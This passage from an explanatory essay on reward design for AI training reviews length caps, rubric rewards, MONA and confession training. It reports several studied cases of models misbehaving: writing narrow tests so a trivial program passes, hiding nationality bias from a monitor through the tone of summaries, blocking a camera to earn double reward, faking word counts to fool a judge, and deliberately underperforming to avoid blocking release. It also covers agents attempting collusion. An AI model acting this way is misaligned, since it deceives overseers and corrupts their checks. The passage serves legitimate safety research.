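Training methods for shorter answers already use caps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a token budget $B$ and adapt the price of length as described above. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers even below the budget while the price is positive, and in their tests it drove the model towards extremely short answers. They therefore charge an answer of $L$ tokens only for the excess:

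$$\max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\;0\right)$$

Once the answers stay within the token budget, the length penalty falls to zero and training rewards only correctness. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, one model used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Another model used 71% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) looks for the shortest answers whose accuracy stays above a threshold, which reverses the goal and the limit of a token budget. The pressure to save stops once a token budget is met, but with an accuracy threshold it continues as long as the model can shorten its answers without failing the accuracy check. The model is therefore likely to lose a habit that protects something unmeasured.

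A moving cap can also keep pushing the model to save more. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) starts the penalty at the median length of the correct answers in each group. As the model learns to write less, that median falls, and the penalty starts at a shorter length. A designer who wants the saving to stop at some point needs a fixed cap.

### One overall grade or many rubric items

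For tasks that no program can check, such as answering a help-desk question, an AI judge can score answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. The designer can add up separate scores for the criteria or ask the judge for one overall grade.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several such rewards for medical answers, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the results on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on an overall grade without a rubric, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge read a rubric for the question and then gave one overall grade. This last method also did better overall than adding up scores for the rubric items, an approach that Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to control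 but potentially brittle. Giving the judge specific criteria therefore improved the results, and adding up separate scores brought no further gain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests why adding rewards together can be worse. An easy criterion adds as much to the total as an equally weighted hard one, so a reminder to drink water can make up for a missed emergency. In one answer, the necessary instruction to call an ambulance came only after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

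The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same medical criteria combined in different ways, then scored it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. The first set resembled the training rubrics. Physicians wrote the second set, which was not used in training, to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Score on rubric-like criteria | Score on the physicians' criteria |
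|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every item must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade guided by the rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but changing how the criteria were combined did. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, a group counts only when the product of its $q_i$ is 1, that is, when the answer meets every criterion in it. In an invented example, a model meets each of a group's two easy criteria 90% of the time and its one hard criterion 20% of the time. Under a sum with equal weights, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward. Under the product, if the criteria are independent, raising the hard one's rate adds $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$, while raising an easy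 one's adds $0.1\times0.9\times0.2=0.018$.

No combination in the table came close to the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the better ones only reduced the damage. The result also varies by subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria or using one overall grade recovered little of the loss, and writing quality improved even when the rewards were summed. AI judges did all the scoring.

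Other researchers keep separate items but use them differently. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of scores as evidence of overall quality and reports a result 1.7 points above standard GRPO. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes items at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. Separate items also have advantages. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

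For the help desk, this evidence favours having a judge give each reply one grade based on specific criteria, or giving no reward to replies that don't solve the customer's problem. If the component scores were simply added together, polite greetings and product names could make up for a useless reply.

### Can a single number express several goals?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a reward expressed as a single number is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. They wrote that such a reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases and preferred a more general solution. Vamplew and colleagues contested this preference in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

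Silver and colleagues' argument is good because a designer who can rank all possible policies can give each a number that reflects the ranking. The number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, the product rule for rubrics produces a single number without letting easy items within a group make up for a hard one.

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards for individual steps and averages over attempts, which is more restrictive than ranking policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that some problems with limits have a best policy that no weighted sum of the rewards can produce. Suppose a system can either do a job worth 10 that causes 4 units of harm, or do nothing. If average harm must not exceed 2, the best policy is to do the job half the time. With a weight of $\lambda$ on harm, the combined reward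 is $10-4\lambda$ for doing the job and 0 for doing nothing. A system maximizing this reward always does the job if $\lambda$ is below 2.5 and never does it if $\lambda$ is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, both options earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor doing the job half the time over any other frequency.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the policy observe the current multiplier, which is the weight on harm. In the example, the system does the job when the multiplier is below 2.5, which raises the multiplier, and then does nothing until it falls below 2.5 again. The system still bases each choice on a single number, but that number now depends on what happened before.

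Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*. A non-Markov reward depends on more than the current situation and action. For example, it could depend on a running record of harm. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) addresses Sutton's more general claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising the sum of a single-number reward.

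A single number can therefore express more than a fixed weighted sum, provided that the designer chooses the right formula and gives the system enough information about the past. Keeping the components separate is still practical, because people who change their minds about a trade-off can combine the recorded scores in a new way. They couldn't do this with only the totals, which don't show how much each component contributed.

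### Properties that no component measures

Limits, separate scaling, caps and rubrics all depend only on the component scores, so they cannot separate two policies with the same scores. In the booking service, a heavily weighted restore test gives the builder a reason to keep the backups but not the input checks, and removing those checks still saves money.

An unmeasured quality can improve incidentally if it is correlated with a measured one. In the GDPO experiments on code, a model rewarded only for passing tests and keeping its output short produced fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile. On one benchmark, the rate of such programs fell from 29.7% to 14.1% with GRPO. Adding a reward component for working programs lowered it to 3.9%, and scaling the components separately lowered it to 2.5%. Measuring the quality therefore made much more difference here than changing how the rewards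 were combined.

Unmeasured qualities can also get worse while every score improves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with an accurate AI judge. Three stronger judges then compared its answers with those of the original model. When given the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without them they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics placed about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on checking that it was true or that it left something out. Each setup had only one training run, so the exact figures could vary.

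If no component measures a property, the remaining way to protect it is to limit how hard the system pursues savings. A cap on rewarded savings does this, and so does a smaller weight on savings if the training method doesn't cancel out the change. With the cap at 20,000 dollars, the builder kept the input checks, which no component measured, because removing them no longer increased its reward.

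Keeping the trained policy close to the original model is a broader restraint of the same kind. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the penalty restored the scores on the physicians' criteria. It also brought rubric scores and answer length back towards those of the original model, so it protected the unmeasured quality mainly by preventing the model from learning.

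## What happens when each stage or output has its own reward?

Limits, caps and separate scaling change how a system's scores add up, but the system still gets credit for everything that follows from its actions. A designer can also choose which results an action gets credit for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this for the steps of a task, and OpenAI has done it for a model's answer and its report on that answer.

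MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training judges an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ by its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces the whole sum with an overseer's judgement:

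$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer rates as useful.

MONA assigns credit to each step separately, although the same policy usually carries out every step. It targets tricks that need at least two steps, where no step would increase the reward on its own.

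### Three artificial tasks

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks that each contained such a trick. They scored both methods the same way, so the methods differed only in whether an early step got credit for later steps.

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a small problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character.

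With ordinary training, the model's reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

This shortcut saves points because the reward includes a penalty for length. Leaving out the sorting function saves eight characters, or 0.016 points, but the program then passes only if every test uses a sorted list. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, gives the test-writing step credit for that later saving. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty made the behaviour particularly strong. Easy tests also made passing more likely, so the saving wasn't the only incentive.

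In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had biased the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

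The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor, because it described English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the agent trained with MONA did not. MONA also worked on an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so its effect doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover this strategy.

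In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published data for a neural-network version of the grid task. Ordinary training led to the camera trick in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to it in none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. However, the researchers had calculated the approval from a perfect solution to the task, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

Heath replaced this approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also need examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for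 cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating.

### How close is this to Hart's separate contracts?

Without any approval, MONA gives a system much the same incentives as Hart's separately paid builder has. An early choice gets no credit for later rewards, so the system has no reason to prepare a shortcut or anything useful. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the grid by setting the approval to zero. Pushing a box towards the hole then earned nothing until the final push, and the agent lost 0.01 points at every step. It learned the task only when it got credit for rewards further ahead.

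An overseer's approval can reward preparation that separate contracts don't. Unlike the government in Hart's model, an overseer who trains an AI system doesn't have to prove quality to a court, so she can reward any useful preparation she recognises.

In the booking service, suppose that the company adds an overseer's approval to the build-only reward. The rewards then depend on what she takes into account, in thousands of dollars:

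| What the overseer counts | Reward for careful storage design | Reward for dropping backups and input checks | Changes the builder makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the build | −5 | −1 | Neither |
| Savings in running costs | +15 | +14 | Both |
| Savings and effects on users | +25 | −26 | Careful design only |

Her estimates can be rough. The careful design is worth 30,000 dollars in savings and benefits to users, but the builder chooses it as long as she values it at more than the 5,000 dollars it costs. The protections stay in place as long as she values removing them at less than 1,000 dollars.

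### What the overseer has to see

An overseer who considers only the savings in effect restores the combined reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward if the approval perfectly predicts the later rewards under that policy. But if those rewards leave out some harm, the policy will include any shortcut that raises them, even if it causes that harm. The overseer therefore has to judge how a step affects the people who rely on the result, not just forecast the later score.

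The loan task shows how easily approval can turn into such a forecast. In one version, the researchers gave each summary to a second model, which they didn't train, and based approval on the result of that model's decision. Nationality began to affect the decisions again, because the trained model learned to influence the second model through the tone of its summaries. The researchers warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. A company that based its approval on an accountant's forecast of running costs would likewise reward the builder for removing the backups.

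However, MONA can prevent some harm that the overseer doesn't recognise, whereas an owner who only approves or rejects proposals would let it through. In the programming task, the model's scores for the tests didn't account for coverage, but MONA still prevented the narrow tests because nothing in the first step's reward favoured them. MONA offers less protection when the harmful step has an obvious benefit. For example, removing backups lowers the storage bill, and an overseer who forgets about disk failures may approve it for that reason.

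MONA also doesn't protect against a shortcut that earns reward within a single step. For example, the programming model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. A builder that has to write the input checks itself can save money immediately by leaving them out. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Even then, the system can gain by making a bad step look useful to the overseer.

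Designers can compromise by giving each action credit for the next few steps. On the grid, this tended to make agents better at the task but also more likely to cheat. In the booking service, the compromise could be worse than either extreme. Suppose the builder got credit for the first month's savings and no approval. The careful design would cost 5,000 dollars and earn about 1,700, while removing the protections would cost 1,000 and earn 1,250, so the builder would make only the harmful change.

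MONA's main disadvantage is that it gives up good ideas that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

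### A separate reward for honesty

If the overseer can't tell what a step will do, the system that took it may have useful information. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to obtain this information by training a version of the company's GPT-5 Thinking model to write a report, or "confession", after an answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the report for accuracy and completeness. Neither this score nor anything the report admits affects the answer's reward.

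Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the reason in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* with a programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. The reward for the answer therefore favours cheating. But once the model has cheated, it can easily use its report to point out the trick, and the judge can easily check the admission against that evidence.

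The rewards have to be separate because otherwise the model can earn more by denying a shortcut than by admitting it. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, a report that the judge accepts earns another, and the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. With separate rewards, the model keeps its point for the shortcut whatever it reports, so an admission adds 0.95 points on average and a denial adds 0.5. If an admission cancelled the point for the shortcut, the model would average 0.95 points in total by admitting it and 1.5 by denying it. Admitting it would then earn more only if the company raised the reward for an accepted report above about 2.2 points.

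Keeping the rewards separate also means that the model can't gain by taking a shortcut just to have something easy to report.

OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by adding a false word count, such as "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. Although the same weak judge scored the model's reports, they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model reported nearly every failure to follow the instructions. It also used the shortcut more often, because the shortcut still earned a reward.

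### How accurate were the reports?

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If a model broke its instructions in only 10% of cases, the same rate would mean it failed to report 44% of its violations.

The article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that when the model misbehaved, it admitted this at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. In five tests for invented facts, it invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its inventions. In another 11% of cases, it admitted inventing something when it hadn't, so about a fifth of its admissions were false. These calculations are approximate because the published shares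 add up to only 95.3%.

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published a comparison of reports before and after a newer version of the training. The training changed the reports little when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed a particular objective, while the original was more often unsure whether it had misbehaved. This makes the reports more useful, but the change could come from more thorough checking as much as from greater honesty.

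Results got worse on one test, in which the model could deliberately answer badly to avoid scoring high enough to block its release. The trained model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to keep its score down. A reader of the report would learn about the errors but might mistake them for a lack of ability.

Barak and colleagues also gave the reports to a monitor meant to detect various influences on a model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the report than with the model's written reasoning, though in some cases the report helped. They point out that many of these tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias, which the reports weren't designed to reveal. The reports have the advantage of still working when the model answers without written reasoning.

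### Do confessions make unseen harm visible?

Separate rewards can help expose harm that nobody measures if the system recognises the harm and the report covers it. In the booking service, the builder might list "customers' records must survive a disk failure" as an implicit requirement and report that it had removed the backups. The company could then restore them before anything went wrong. If the builder left that requirement off its list, the rest of the report could be accurate and still not mention the danger. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but fail to raise one that nobody thought to ask about.

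A system can't report harm it hasn't detected. Confessions could help when a coding agent recognises a security risk and writes insecure code anyway. But a builder that mistakes faulty input checks for sound ones will report that they are sound, and the harm will stay hidden. An honest report could make matters worse if the company treats it as a substitute for a security test.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services lack important protections, and the builder knows about 30 of them. If its reports are as accurate as those in the tests for invented facts, it will report about 28 of the 30, along with roughly 200 false alarms from the 950 sound services. An inspector who follows up these reports will find 28 problems in about 225 inspections, compared with about 11 if she picked services at random. But she will miss most of the 20 cases that the builder doesn't know about, because she will find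 one only if a false alarm happens to lead her to it.

A confession reveals harm, but if the company penalises the builder for what it admits, the builder has a reason to stay silent. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that such reports may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this training favours both dishonest systems and well-behaved ones.

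The company can still use the reports to repair services and decide which tests it needs. If the reports reveal missing backups, the company can add a monthly restore test to the builder's reward. The test would penalise a missing backup whether or not the builder had reported it.

### Different systems for different stages

A company can also have one AI system build the service and another run it, just as the government in Hart's model hires two firms. But the builder still has an incentive to take a shortcut if it is rewarded for what happens later. In the loan task, the summariser's reward depended on the decision, so it learned to influence a completely separate decision-maker.

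Using separate systems can also lose information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a supervising system that gives parts of a task to others. Each system can process only a limited amount of text, and the supervisor usually sees the others' results but not their reasoning. They use the economists' term "agency loss" for the gap between what the supervisor intended and what it gets. They argue for the comparison with economics but don't measure the loss, and they emphasise systems that develop goals of their own. But a gap can also arise when every system is perfectly obedient, because each has a different reward.

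For example, suppose one data format saves the builder 1,000 dollars and another saves the operator 6,000. A single system with a combined reward would choose the second format, while a separately rewarded builder would choose the first and waste 5,000 dollars. The company could require the second format if it knew about the difference.

The company could also let the operator score the builder's plans, since the operator knows most about running costs. That would encourage the builder to use the right format, but an operator rewarded only for savings would give a high score to a plan without backups. The company would need someone else to judge the effect on users.

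The second stage can matter a lot. In the loan task, the reward was only about half as high when an untrained model made the decisions from the MONA-trained model's summaries. Some of this gap was due to the second model's lack of training, so a system trained for its own stage might do better.

Separate rewards can also remove harmful coordination. By the end of ordinary training, a similar share of the reward depended on the model making the decisions itself, partly because it had become better at reading the hints about nationality it had hidden in its own summaries. A separately trained decision-maker would have less opportunity to learn to read those hints.

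Separate systems might still learn to cooperate against the designer's interests. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and sometimes used their opening bids to signal how much they could pay, but eventually returned to competing. The researchers suspect that problems with the training setup prevented a stable arrangement, and they call the result inconclusive. Repeated dealings, which encouraged good work among the student builders, can also give AI systems a reason to collude.
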